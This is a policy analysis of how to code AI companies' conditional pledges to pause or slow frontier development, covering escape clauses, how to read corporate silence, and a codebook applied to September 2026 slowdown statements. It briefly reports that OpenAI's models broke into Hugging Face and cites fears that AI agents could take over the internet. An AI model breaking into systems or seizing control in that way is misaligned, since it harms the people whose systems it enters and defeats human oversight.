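Under the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's rule on critical models, a company carries on until a condition is met, and then it must stop. An escape clause instead allows a company to drop a restraint once a condition is met.

Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer develops or releases a system with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" what the rival had done. It could then make the change only if it judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announced the change publicly, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of the framework had a shorter version, "we may adjust our requirements", which applied only if a rival "releases" a risky system.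 The framework also covers a rival that develops one.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause. Its limits have some value, since a public announcement would at least let outsiders see that OpenAI had used it. But OpenAI decides what counts as "comparable" and whether overall risk has increased. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also relative, so OpenAI could meet it with very few safeguards if the rival had almost none.

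A condition that is likely to be met strengthens a promise if it triggers restraint, but weakens it if it lets the company out of the promise. An entry that reads only "conditional on rivals: likely" doesn't show which kind of condition it describes. OpenAI's escape condition seems fairly likely to be met, because some developers of capable models have never published a safety framework.

The direction of a condition also determines what a company must do when nobody knows the facts. "We will pause if our rivals have paused" and "We will pause unless a rival is still training" would require the same conduct if everyone knew what rivals were doing, but training is easy to hide. The first promise lets a company keep training until someone shows that its rivals have stopped, while the second requires it to stay paused until someone shows that they haven't. OpenAI took on the burden of proof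 in the second promise by requiring itself to confirm a rival's conduct first.

Escape clauses are common in trade law and can be useful. World Trade Organization members may temporarily restrict a surge of imports that seriously harms a domestic industry, but they must investigate first and may have to compensate their trading partners. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses help governments reach agreements they would otherwise avoid, as long as using the clause carries some burden. Otherwise, governments would use it whenever it suited them. If OpenAI used its clause, the burden would be mostly embarrassment, plus whatever it takes to gather the evidence.

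### Governments and "the whole world"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. Advocates of AI safety applauded him online, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, which quotes the exchange.

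The answer commits Google DeepMind to very little. Chang asked whether Hassabis would *advocate* for a pause, not whether he would stop any training run. His reply, "I think so", is a hedged endorsement and expresses his own view. Chang had asked about companies, but Hassabis made the condition harder to meet by adding that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. An outsider could probably tell whether the world had agreed, but Hassabis can do little to bring that about.

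His conditions have not always been so demanding. In February 2025 he had told Axios that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). But the standards body he proposed in July 2026 would answer to the US government. The industry would pay for the body, which could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year and had spent months briefing officials and rival companies.

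These statements are about different things, so they don't prove that Hassabis changed his mind. But one government creating one agency is far more likely than worldwide agreement, and he was working to get the agency created. The July plan is still an endorsement of a policy. It would become a conditional promise only if he added that Google DeepMind would slow down when the new body asked.

A statement that mentions governments is not always conditional on government action. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says pacing should combine collective action by the leading developers with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. In that passage, OpenAI neither promises to slow down once governments act nor refuses to slow down before they do, so a coder should not treat the statement as conditional.

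### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

In an essay published on 4 June, Anthropic argued that AI systems might soon be able to design and train their own successors. The company thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced development. In the essay's central sentence, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed that let developers verify whether others around the world had really stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed down or paused.

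"We expect that we would" is weaker than "we will" because it only forecasts the company's own behaviour, so the best code for force is "intends", with a hedge. One condition depends on rivals' conduct and the other on a technical advance. Anthropic acknowledged that both would be hard to meet. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic cited the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as proof that countries can verify such agreements, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build.

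Anthropic also made unconditional promises that a headline about a pause would leave out. It wrote that its research institute "will conduct research" and take action to help build the verification systems, and that the company would organise discussions with governments, rivals and others in the coming months and publish the results. These promises are modest but firm, and an outsider can check most of them. They also bear on the condition, since better verification would make a coordinated pause more likely. The coder should enter them separately, as commitments with a different object.

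Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) accurately described the pause as a "conditional, collective action" and criticized Anthropic for offering only a "vague willingness to participate". The criticism is fair, because Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but specified none of these.

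Anthropic's release of two new models on 9 June broke no promise, because neither of its conditions for a pause held five days after the essay appeared. Fudan's analysis is therefore less persuasive when it treats the release as out of line with Anthropic's call for a pause. Its other objection is that no pause could cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source projects. That is a serious problem for a worldwide ban, but Anthropic's condition covers only developers at or near the frontier.

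### How climate pledges and bill positions handle conditions

Climate negotiators have for years split pledges into an unconditional part and a conditional part. In its 2016 plan under the Paris Agreement, Indonesia pledged to cut its 2030 emissions to 29 per cent below what they would otherwise have been, and to as much as 41 per cent below with international support. The UN Environment Programme's annual *Emissions Gap Report* projects global warming separately for unconditional pledges alone and for both kinds together. Readers can then see what countries have promised to do regardless and how much more depends on others.

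The same approach would suit Anthropic's essay. Combining its promised research and discussions with its conditional slowdown would exaggerate what Anthropic had promised to do by itself, while ignoring the conditional slowdown would leave out the essay's most important statement.

Splitting a pledge doesn't clarify its condition, though. Before 2020 the European Union had an unconditional target of cutting emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level, and it offered to cut them by 30 per cent if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and developing countries contributed adequately. The EU never adopted the higher target, and because "comparable" is vague, it would have been hard to prove that it should have. Its emissions in 2020 were more than 30 per cent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic, so the unmet condition was a poor predictor of the outcome.

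Organisations that write to California's legislators about a bill often label their position "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". Neither label means support for the bill as it stands. If the bill isn't changed, an organisation that wrote "oppose unless amended" opposes it, while one that wrote "support if amended" withholds its support but doesn't necessarily oppose it. Coding these positions as "opposes" and "supports" would make the two organisations appear to be on opposite sides, even though both want changes.

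In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic took a "support if amended" position on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, meaning that it did not support the text as written. Among other changes, it asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and to drop a proposed new regulator. Legislators made several of the changes it wanted. In August, Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill was much improved and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

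The July label therefore predicted the direction of Anthropic's stance but overstated its strength. The condition was largely met, but Anthropic then gave a hedged judgement in the bill's favour rather than the plain support the label had suggested. The August bill also gave the state less power than the July one. A coder needs to record which version each letter was about, or Anthropic will seem to have changed its mind about a single text.

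### When each company waits for the other

Suppose companies P and Q each announce, "We will pause if the other does." Both promises are firm, but they may not lead to a pause. Both companies keep their word if both pause or if both keep training. The promises rule out only the cases where one company pauses and the other doesn't.

That can still change the companies' incentives. The table below gives each company's score for each outcome, with P's score first. The numbers are invented, but their order matches the usual description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all slowed down but whoever slows alone loses.

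| | Q pauses | Q trains |
|---|---|---|
| **P pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **P trains** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without any promises, P does better by training, whatever Q does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Q pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if Q trains. Q faces the same choice, so both train and both get 1. If both are sure to keep their conditional promises, neither will train while the other pauses. Then either both get 3 or both get 1, and both prefer 3.

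Whether two companies' conditional promises lead to a pause depends on the wording. If each company says it will pause *once the other has paused*, each waits for the other and neither pauses. If each says it will pause *on 1 March, provided the other has published this same promise by then*, both are committed to pausing on that date once both promises are public. Treaties often work like this. The Paris Agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had joined, so no country had to take on its duties alone.

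This version depends on what the other company promises rather than what it does, which is harder to observe, so each company is exposed if the other cheats. P and Q could fix this by adding an escape clause that lets either company resume training if an inspector finds that the other is still training. If both companies instead used Anthropic's June sentence, neither would be bound to pause, because each would only expect to pause and both would be waiting for verification systems that don't yet exist.

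*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, ties every developer's pause to the same outside event, which avoids the deadlock because no developer has to wait for a rival to go first. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the others pause work on similar models once they are notified.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. One relies on voluntary action and public pressure, and the others rely on an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. The auditor would be especially useful to a coder, because an organisation that tests several companies' models can tell all of them, and perhaps the public, when the condition holds. But Alaga and Schuett concede that deciding what counts as failing a test is one of the hardest parts of the scheme, and that an agreement among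 competitors to stop work could violate antitrust law.

### Credible promises or free ones

People who defend conditional promises argue that competition makes unconditional ones hard to believe. A company that stopped alone could lose its lead and its investors, so outsiders may reasonably suspect that it would drop the promise. Anthropic's later changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy add to that suspicion. Anthropic also argued in June that a pause by one company would change who was in front but achieve little else. On this view, a promise to stop if competitors also stop is more credible than an unconditional one, because the company would have a reason to keep it.

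Critics reply that a promise is easy to make if nobody expects its condition to be met. Robert Wright of Nonzero called Hassabis's answer at Davos "a pretty easy thing to say", since no one thought all the other companies would agree to a pause anytime soon. Hassabis could be praised for the answer in January and continue training models with no risk of being held to it.

Wright's criticism is convincing about Davos, but it doesn't apply to every condition. OpenAI's critical threshold was a condition the company eventually had to face, and doing so delayed some research. The defenders' argument only works for conditions that a rival could satisfy. If Hassabis had said which five companies would have to join and what each would have to do, any of them could have tested him by accepting.

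Coders can record whether the speaker has done anything to bring the condition about, though they can't measure sincerity. Hassabis spent months on briefings for a watchdog, and Anthropic promised to work on verification, so both count as having done something. Both efforts involve little sacrifice compared with stopping a training run, which makes them weak evidence that either company would pause. If a company lobbied against the law its promise depended on, that would be much stronger evidence that it wouldn't pause.

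## What a company's silence can show

Most AI companies have said nothing about most proposals, which leaves a coder no statement to read. Their silence is weaker evidence of opposition than commentators often assume. These commentators reason that a company in favour would have said so. Economists have worked out when that reasoning holds, and it fits a seller hiding a bad product much better than a company that has taken no public position on slowing down.

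### Why silence can be bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can reveal or withhold information about a product. Buyers in the model expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes a similar argument about sellers who know more than their customers. Economists call the result "unraveling" because sellers stop withholding information one after another.

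Suppose an outside laboratory has tested five AI companies for safety and scored them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The public knows the five scores but not which company got which. Any company can publish a certificate of its score for free, nobody can forge one, and every company wants to look as safe as possible.

| Step | Scores of the silent companies | What the public assumes about each of them | Who gains by publishing |
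|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | The companies with 10 and 8 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 | The company with 6 |
| 3 | 4, 2 | 3 | The company with 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Nobody |

At the start, the public gives every silent company the average score of 6, so the two best companies publish to show that they score higher. That lowers the average for the rest, so the next company has a reason to publish, and so on. The company with the worst score can stay silent, but by then everyone knows its score. Companies that can think ahead will publish straight away.

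If positions on a pause worked like these certificates, a coder could safely record a silent company as an opponent.

### What has to be true for this to work

In this example, the public knows that every company has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers might withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't harm the business. One of his answers is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has any information to release.

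Now suppose there are 100 companies and the laboratory has tested only 50 of them, with ten at each of the five scores. The public can't tell which companies were tested. Companies with a 10, 8 or 6 still publish, but a company with a 4 now does better by saying nothing, because it can pass for one that was never tested. That leaves 70 silent companies: 50 with no score to hide, ten with a 4 and ten with a 2. If the public assumes that untested companies would average 6, it will rate a silent company at about 5.1, not far below average.

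An AI company can easily be in the position of those 50. When a rival publishes a new proposal, the company may not have decided what it thinks, or its executives may disagree. From outside, its silence looks the same as that of a company that has decided against the proposal and would rather not say so.

The example also assumes that publishing has no downside. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if it does. In the version where all five companies have scores, suppose publishing hurts a company as much as losing 3.5 points, perhaps because rivals could learn from the certificate how its model works. The company with a 10 still publishes, since 6.5 is better than the five-company average of 6. The other four then average 5. The company with an 8 would get only 4.5 by publishing, so it stays quiet alongside the company with a 2. In lecture slides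 on Verrecchia's model, Zhu explains that traders who see a company withhold information can't be sure whether the news is bad or good.

Taking a position on a slowdown can also hurt a company by worrying investors, annoying a government, or giving critics a quotation to use later. Companies also have to think about antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett saw as a problem for any agreement among competitors to stop work. A lawyer might well advise a chief executive not to praise a rival's pause proposal in public, even if the chief executive agrees with it.

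Two more differences seem to me the most serious. First, everyone agrees on which safety scores are better, but not on which position on a pause is better. Support may please a company's researchers and alarm its shareholders, so there is no obvious "best" company to speak first and start the unraveling. Second, nobody can forge the laboratory's certificate, but a company that privately dislikes a pause can still post that it supports one, so a coder learns less from which companies stay quiet.

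### How people actually read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender learns a secret number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or send nothing, but cannot lie. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses high, and the receiver earns more for guessing accurately. If unraveling were complete, a receiver who got no number would guess 1.

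The senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts, showing favourable numbers and withholding unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of a missing number unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. If senders hide only 1s and 2s, and hide them equally often, the right guess after silence is 1.5. A receiver who guesses 3 is treating the silence as uninformative. Jin and colleagues also found that senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, and that senders who expected high guesses withheld more.

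Shoppers and cinemagoers make similar mistakes. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. The low-fat dressings already had labels, while most of the fattiest ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales after the law took effect, so some buyers had evidently not guessed that a missing label suggested high fat. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, looked at 1,303 widely released films, including some that distributors had kept from critics until opening day. The withheld films took 10 to 30 per cent more at the box office than comparable films that critics had seen.

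The receivers in the experiment knew that the sender had a number and could show it for free. Similarly, a dressing always contains some amount of fat, and a finished film is good or bad whether or not critics have seen it. But someone reading about AI companies doesn't know whether a silent company has a position at all, and may well be too suspicious of its silence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that coders should be more suspicious of silent AI companies.

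Coders can give themselves feedback by going back to every "nothing found" entry after, say, three months and recording what the company has said since. After a few years they would have some evidence about how often silence comes before support and how often before opposition, which people now mostly guess.

### Companies that keep good news quiet

Unraveling predicts that a company with good news will announce it. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) studied companies that had earned an environmental certification but did not publicise it. They explain the silence as a way of avoiding charges of hypocrisy. Advertising a green certificate invites people to compare it with the rest of the company's record, so a company with an awkward record may prefer to stay silent.

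These companies had adopted good practices without announcing them, so a coder who looked only at their own statements would have underrated them. Researchers had long worried about the opposite problem, companies that announce a good practice without really adopting it.

AI companies that speak up for restraint run the same risk, and they are easier targets than companies that say nothing. When employees petitioned for pacing tools in July, Steven Sinofsky replied that their companies "could just stop". In September, after several chief executives had endorsed slower development, the former Trump official David Sacks effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

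The comparison is limited because outsiders can find out that a company holds a certificate it hasn't mentioned, but no outside body records what AI companies privately think about a pause. The study makes it plausible that some silent companies are sympathetic to a pause, but it doesn't show how many.

### When international law reads silence as acceptance

States ignore most of what other states do, so international lawyers also need a rule about silence. In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as law. Under these conclusions, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, but only if states "were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction".

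The commission explains both conditions in its commentary. A state is in a position to react if it knows, or should know, about the practice and has enough time and ability to respond. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice affects the state's own rights or interests.

The International Court of Justice used similar reasoning in 2008, when Malaysia and Singapore both claimed Pedra Branca, an island at the entrance to the Singapore Strait. Singapore had acted as the owner for decades, investigating shipwrecks in the surrounding waters and installing military communications equipment on the island, and Malaysia had not protested. The court remarked that "silence may also speak", though only where another state's conduct calls for a response, and awarded the island to Singapore. It also relied on a 1953 statement by an official of Johor, now part of Malaysia, that Johor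 did not claim ownership of the island.

Lawyers infer acceptance from silence, whereas commentators on AI usually infer refusal. Lawyers have good reason to do so, because a state would normally object to someone else taking over its island rather than risk losing it. An AI company loses nothing comparable by ignoring a rival's essay.

The two parts of the test still work for companies, as some invented situations show.

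| Situation | Could the company react? | Did the situation call for a reaction? | What its silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival published a pause proposal three days ago | Barely | No | Very little |
| A reporter asked the company by name and gave it two weeks | Yes | To some extent | It would rather not take a public position yet |
| A regulator proposed a rule that would bind the company and invited comments for 60 days | Yes | Yes | It can live with the rule, or has left the objecting to a trade association |
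| A campaign listed the company as a supporter, and the company knew | Yes | Strongly | It accepts the listing |

Coders should also check whether the company was free to speak. For example, lawyers may advise a company preparing to go public to say as little as possible for several months.

### How much silence should change an estimate

Probabilities make it easier to see when silence is evidence of opposition. The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 companies, 300 support a proposal, 400 are undecided and 300 oppose it. If companies have little reason to speak, half of the supporters, 90 per cent of the undecided and 60 per cent of the opponents stay silent.

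| | Supporters | Undecided | Opponents | Total | Opponents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 300 | 400 | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Silent, with little reason to speak | 150 | 360 | 180 | 690 | 26% |
| Silent, with strong reason to speak | 15 | 160 | 180 | 355 | 51% |

In the second row, learning that a company is silent *lowers* the chance that it is an opponent, from 30 to 26 per cent. Undecided companies are the quietest, so a silent company is most likely to be one of them.

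The third row models a change, such as a public deadline for signing a statement that many customers admire. Only 5 per cent of supporters now stay silent, as do 40 per cent of undecided companies. Opponents stay silent as often as before. The chance that a silent company is an opponent rises to 51 per cent.

Supporters account for only about a quarter of that rise. If supporters alone had spoken more often, and 90 per cent of the undecided companies had stayed silent, opponents would have made up 32 per cent of the silent group. Anyone who treats silence as opposition therefore has to explain why an undecided company would have spoken, perhaps to say that it was still thinking, and commentators seldom try to.

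Silence raises the probability that a company is an opponent only if opponents are more likely to stay silent than companies as a whole. In both cases, 60 per cent of opponents stay silent, compared with 69 per cent of all companies in the first case and 35.5 per cent in the second.

Even a 51 per cent chance that a silent company opposes a proposal would not justify recording "opposes" in a dataset, since about half of such entries would be wrong. Silence from several companies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the silences may share a cause. If four rivals are all waiting to see what the others say, an analyst can't treat their silences as four independent pieces of evidence.

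### Four kinds of missing statement

Some of the trackers described earlier give a company no credit when they find no evidence, which makes missing evidence look like a failure. Researchers who study lobbying handle this better. InfluenceMap, the think tank behind the LobbyMap platform, scores companies' positions on climate policy from −2 to +2, where zero means a neutral or mixed position. It uses separate marks for items its analysts could not score and items that do not apply to the company.

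Some American states ask lobbyists to declare where their clients stand on each bill. In Colorado a lobbyist can report supporting a bill, opposing it, seeking to amend it or "monitoring" it. CHORUS, a dataset of interest groups' positions in state legislatures, draws on official records of this kind. A "monitoring" entry is more useful to a coder than an empty cell because it shows that the organisation knew about the bill and had not declared a side. However, a lobbyist might also choose the word to keep a client out of a dispute.

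AI companies don't have to file anything similar about proposals to slow down, so coders have to distinguish between kinds of missing statement themselves. At least four kinds need their own labels.

| Label | Example | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | A search of a company's website, its executives' posts and the news turns up no mention of a proposal | Search terms, sources and dates |
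| Asked and declined | Meta declined to comment when CNN asked about the July petition | Who asked, the exact question, the deadline and any reply |
| Spoke on the topic but not the proposal | Zuckerberg discussed access to superintelligence but not the petition's request for pacing tools | The words, coded under their own object |
| Not applicable | Someone asks when a company that only resells other developers' models will pause its training runs | Why the question does not apply |

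The coder should record that the invented Company E was asked about a pause and did not reply. This differs from declining to comment, because a company that declines has at least read the question, while an unanswered message may have been caught by a spam filter. Neither declining to comment nor failing to reply amounts to rejecting the proposal.

The reliability of a "nothing found" result depends as much on the dates the search covers as on the hours spent searching. Someone who searched Google DeepMind's statements from just one week in June 2026 could have reported silence about pausing, even though Demis Hassabis had answered a question about it at Davos in January.

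### Asking the company directly

A coder who finds nothing can write to the company. The Brennan Center's published emails show how much the result depends on patience. On 18 December 2024 the center asked companies to describe their progress on voluntary AI pledges by "Monday, January 16th", but the 16th was a Thursday. Arm, a chip designer, asked which day was right, then sent its response on the evening of the 16th.

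ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, answered the original request within hours by pointing to an update it had already published. Google sent a long reply, organised by commitment, one day after the deadline. On 23 January, when the institute was already finalising its report, Amazon wrote that it was still waiting for information because of "multiple unexpected absences". Its answer arrived on 28 January, twelve days late.

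A coder who stopped on the evening of the deadline would have recorded Google and Amazon as silent, though both were preparing answers. Amazon said its answer was delayed because people were away from work. If large companies can need six weeks to describe things they have already done, they could reasonably take longer to state a new position on slowing down.

Each emailed request also listed the material the institute had already collected about the company, which is a practice worth copying. For Gen, a cybersecurity company, one entry read "no materials found", so Gen could see exactly what was missing and had a chance to supply it.

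These requests were for progress reports, which encourage a company to list its achievements. A request about a slowdown should instead quote the proposal and ask whether the company supports it, opposes it, has no position or would rather not answer. Offering "no position" lets an undecided company say so, which gives the coder a statement to record instead of a gap.

### Bounds instead of zeros

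Filling empty cells with zero so that scores can be totaled works no better for stance than it did for force. On a stance scale from −1 for opposition to +1 for support, zero means neutral, and the search found no evidence of neutrality, opposition or support.

Suppose ten companies could have responded to a proposal. Four supported it, one opposed it, and a search found nothing from the other five.

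| How the analyst treats the five silent companies | Average stance | Share in support |
|---|---|---|
| Enters them as zero | 0.3 | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 0.6 | 80% |
| Assumes all five oppose | −0.2 | 40% |
| Assumes all five support | 0.8 | 90% |

Leaving the silent companies out is better than entering zeros, but it assumes they resemble the ones that spoke. They may not, since companies that support a popular proposal have more reason to speak. The last two rows avoid that assumption by giving the lowest and highest levels of support the data allow. An analyst could report that five of the ten companies took a position, that four of those five were in favour, and that support among all ten is between 40 and 90 per cent.

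The economist Charles Manski has long argued for reporting bounds like these, even though they are often very wide. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but make the conclusions less believable, which he calls the "law of decreasing credibility". An analyst who believes that at most two of the five silent companies oppose the proposal can state that assumption and raise the lower bound on the average to 0.1, the value if two companies are opposed and three are neutral. Readers can then decide whether they believe the assumption.

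The calculation should exclude companies coded "not applicable", because they have no undisclosed answer to the question. If two of the five silent companies are coded this way, eight companies remain, and support lies between 50 and 87.5 per cent. Companies that declined to comment, or that spoke only about something related, stay in the calculation as unknowns.

### The silence of June 2026

Anthropic published its conditional proposal for a pause on Thursday 4 June 2026. By the following Sunday, Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News* (2026) had reported that no rival had answered, naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It wrote of their silence, "That absence isn't neutral," but a table on the same page labelled all four companies "neutral".

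Both descriptions go beyond the evidence. "Neutral" is a position, and none of the four had stated it. The claim that their silence was significant depended on AI companies watching each other in real time, so that "if a response were coming quickly, it would have come". Tech Jack Solutions dated Anthropic's announcement to 5 June and counted 48 hours of silence. Counting from 4 June gives three days, including a weekend.

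The companies had probably all seen the essay, but they had little time to agree on a reply, and nothing in the essay required one. Anthropic had promised to organise discussions over the coming months and had set no deadline. The right entry for each company was "nothing found, 4 to 7 June", with a date to check again. Tech Jack Solutions itself suggested watching for a formal response over the next 30 days, which was a much better test than checking over a single weekend.

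On 12 September, a hundred days after Anthropic's essay, Dario Amodei published another essay calling for the pace of development to be controlled. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, endorsed it about an hour later. Sam Altman followed that afternoon and Hassabis that evening. Berkowitz noted that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, so anyone who had recorded those absences as opposition now had to explain why he had suddenly changed his position. The leadership of Meta, the fourth company, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

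The speed of those replies lends some support to the June article. Chief executives can clearly answer a rival within hours, so their silence in June may well mean that none of them was ready to endorse Anthropic's proposal that weekend. But the silence did not show which of them would later endorse it, since the same blank entry preceded three endorsements and one refusal.

We can't tell from September what the four companies thought in June, either. In between, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand AI workers signed a petition, and OpenAI paused some of its own training. The September essay also made a different proposal from the June one. Musk, Altman and Hassabis may have changed their minds, or they may have been sympathetic all along and waited for a version they could agree to.

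## A codebook applied to the September 2026 slowdown statements

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. Leaders of three rival companies endorsed it the same day, and several more executives had given their views by 16 September. Some of the replies were only a few words long. Sorting them into "for" and "against" is much easier than working out what each speaker promised to do.

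### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents with similar faults but greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet.

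His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators: each company at the frontier gives a team from an outside organisation "ongoing, employee-like access", so that the team can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.
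3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

Amodei made a promise about the evaluators: "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." He presented the other two steps as ones that companies and governments would have to take together.

Under the slowdown Amodei wanted, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, he added that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

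Amodei described several possible agreements for the global step, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought getting rival governments to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

### The replies

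Elon Musk shared the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman wrote a longer reply, which the blogger Manton Reece reproduced in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman began, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea, and we will do the same", and said OpenAI would have more to share soon. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", and added, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct".

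*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, includes these and other views. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, said the company welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" (alignment means making a model's behaviour match human intentions). He said Microsoft also liked the idea of embedded evaluators but insisted that the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities".

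Mark Zuckerberg wrote that every lab already has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires, and can take its own steps to do so. Jensen Huang thought each company should pace itself until it was confident the market would appreciate its product. He said, "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations."

Altman later explained that by pacing he meant that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", not that it should stop. According to ABC News, he also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. A company can address safety in many ways besides slowing down, so coders should not read this second statement as a promise to slow down unilaterally.

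### Seven fields and their rules

The codebook below is an illustration made for this report, not an established instrument. It draws on the treaty lawyers' tests, the studies of corporate reports and the better practices of the existing trackers.

| Field | What the coder enters | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One act or policy | Name the act that the words are about, and split a sentence that covers several |
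| Stance | Supports, opposes or mixed | Use the speaker's own words about the object, not the headline or the tone |
| Force | Acknowledges, endorses, intends, commits, or none | Ask what would put the speaker in the wrong. If two steps fit, enter the lower |
| Condition | The event and who judges it, or none | Enter a condition only if the speaker names an event, an arrangement or an act by others. Otherwise record a hedge |
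| Precision | How many of three details the speaker gives: who, what and when | Count a detail only if an outsider could use it to check |
| Speaker authority | Company, executive's own view, or employees | Enter "company" only if the speaker has the office to bind it and the words speak for it |
| Type of silence | Nothing found, asked and declined, spoke on the topic but not the proposal, or not applicable | Enter "nothing found" only with a record of the search |

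The force category needs a "none" code for people who oppose something without committing to do anything. These people have taken a position, so "none" does not mean silence.

Each rule gets harder to apply when the wording is awkward, and the September statements contain a doubtful case for every field.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) correctly reported that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But the headline continues "and says OpenAI will do the same", so a hurried reader would think OpenAI had promised to slow down. In Altman's post, "the same" refers to admitting evaluators. A coder therefore enters evaluator access as the object of OpenAI's promise and codes its position on the slowdown as agreement only.

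The phrase "pace the frontier" can cause a similar mistake. The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which has since reached 1,386 signatories, asked for tools that would make pacing possible. In his September essay, Amodei borrowed the phrase to refer to an actual slowdown. Supporting the petition therefore does not necessarily mean supporting the essay.

In the words Huamani quotes, Zuckerberg argued that each lab can and should look after its own pace, which makes coordination unnecessary. The quotation doesn't include "I oppose a coordinated slowdown", but coders should enter "opposes" for stance when someone answers a proposal by arguing that nobody needs it. His July remarks about access to superintelligence are different because they did not address the petition's request.

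**Force.** A few days before the essay appeared, OpenAI published a post by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. He wrote that the company "will advocate for compatible international approaches" to questions that included when development should slow or stop. The "will" applies to advocacy, so OpenAI has committed to lobbying for such approaches but has only endorsed slowing down. It could keep this commitment by lobbying, even if no slowdown followed.

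**Condition.** Hassabis's remark that the details "need working through" is a hedge rather than a condition, because he didn't specify which details or what would settle them. Nadella's objection is closer to a condition. He said that pacing "must have broad representation" across countries and fields, including academia, and such an arrangement either exists or doesn't. The condition is still vague, because he didn't say how broad the representation must be.

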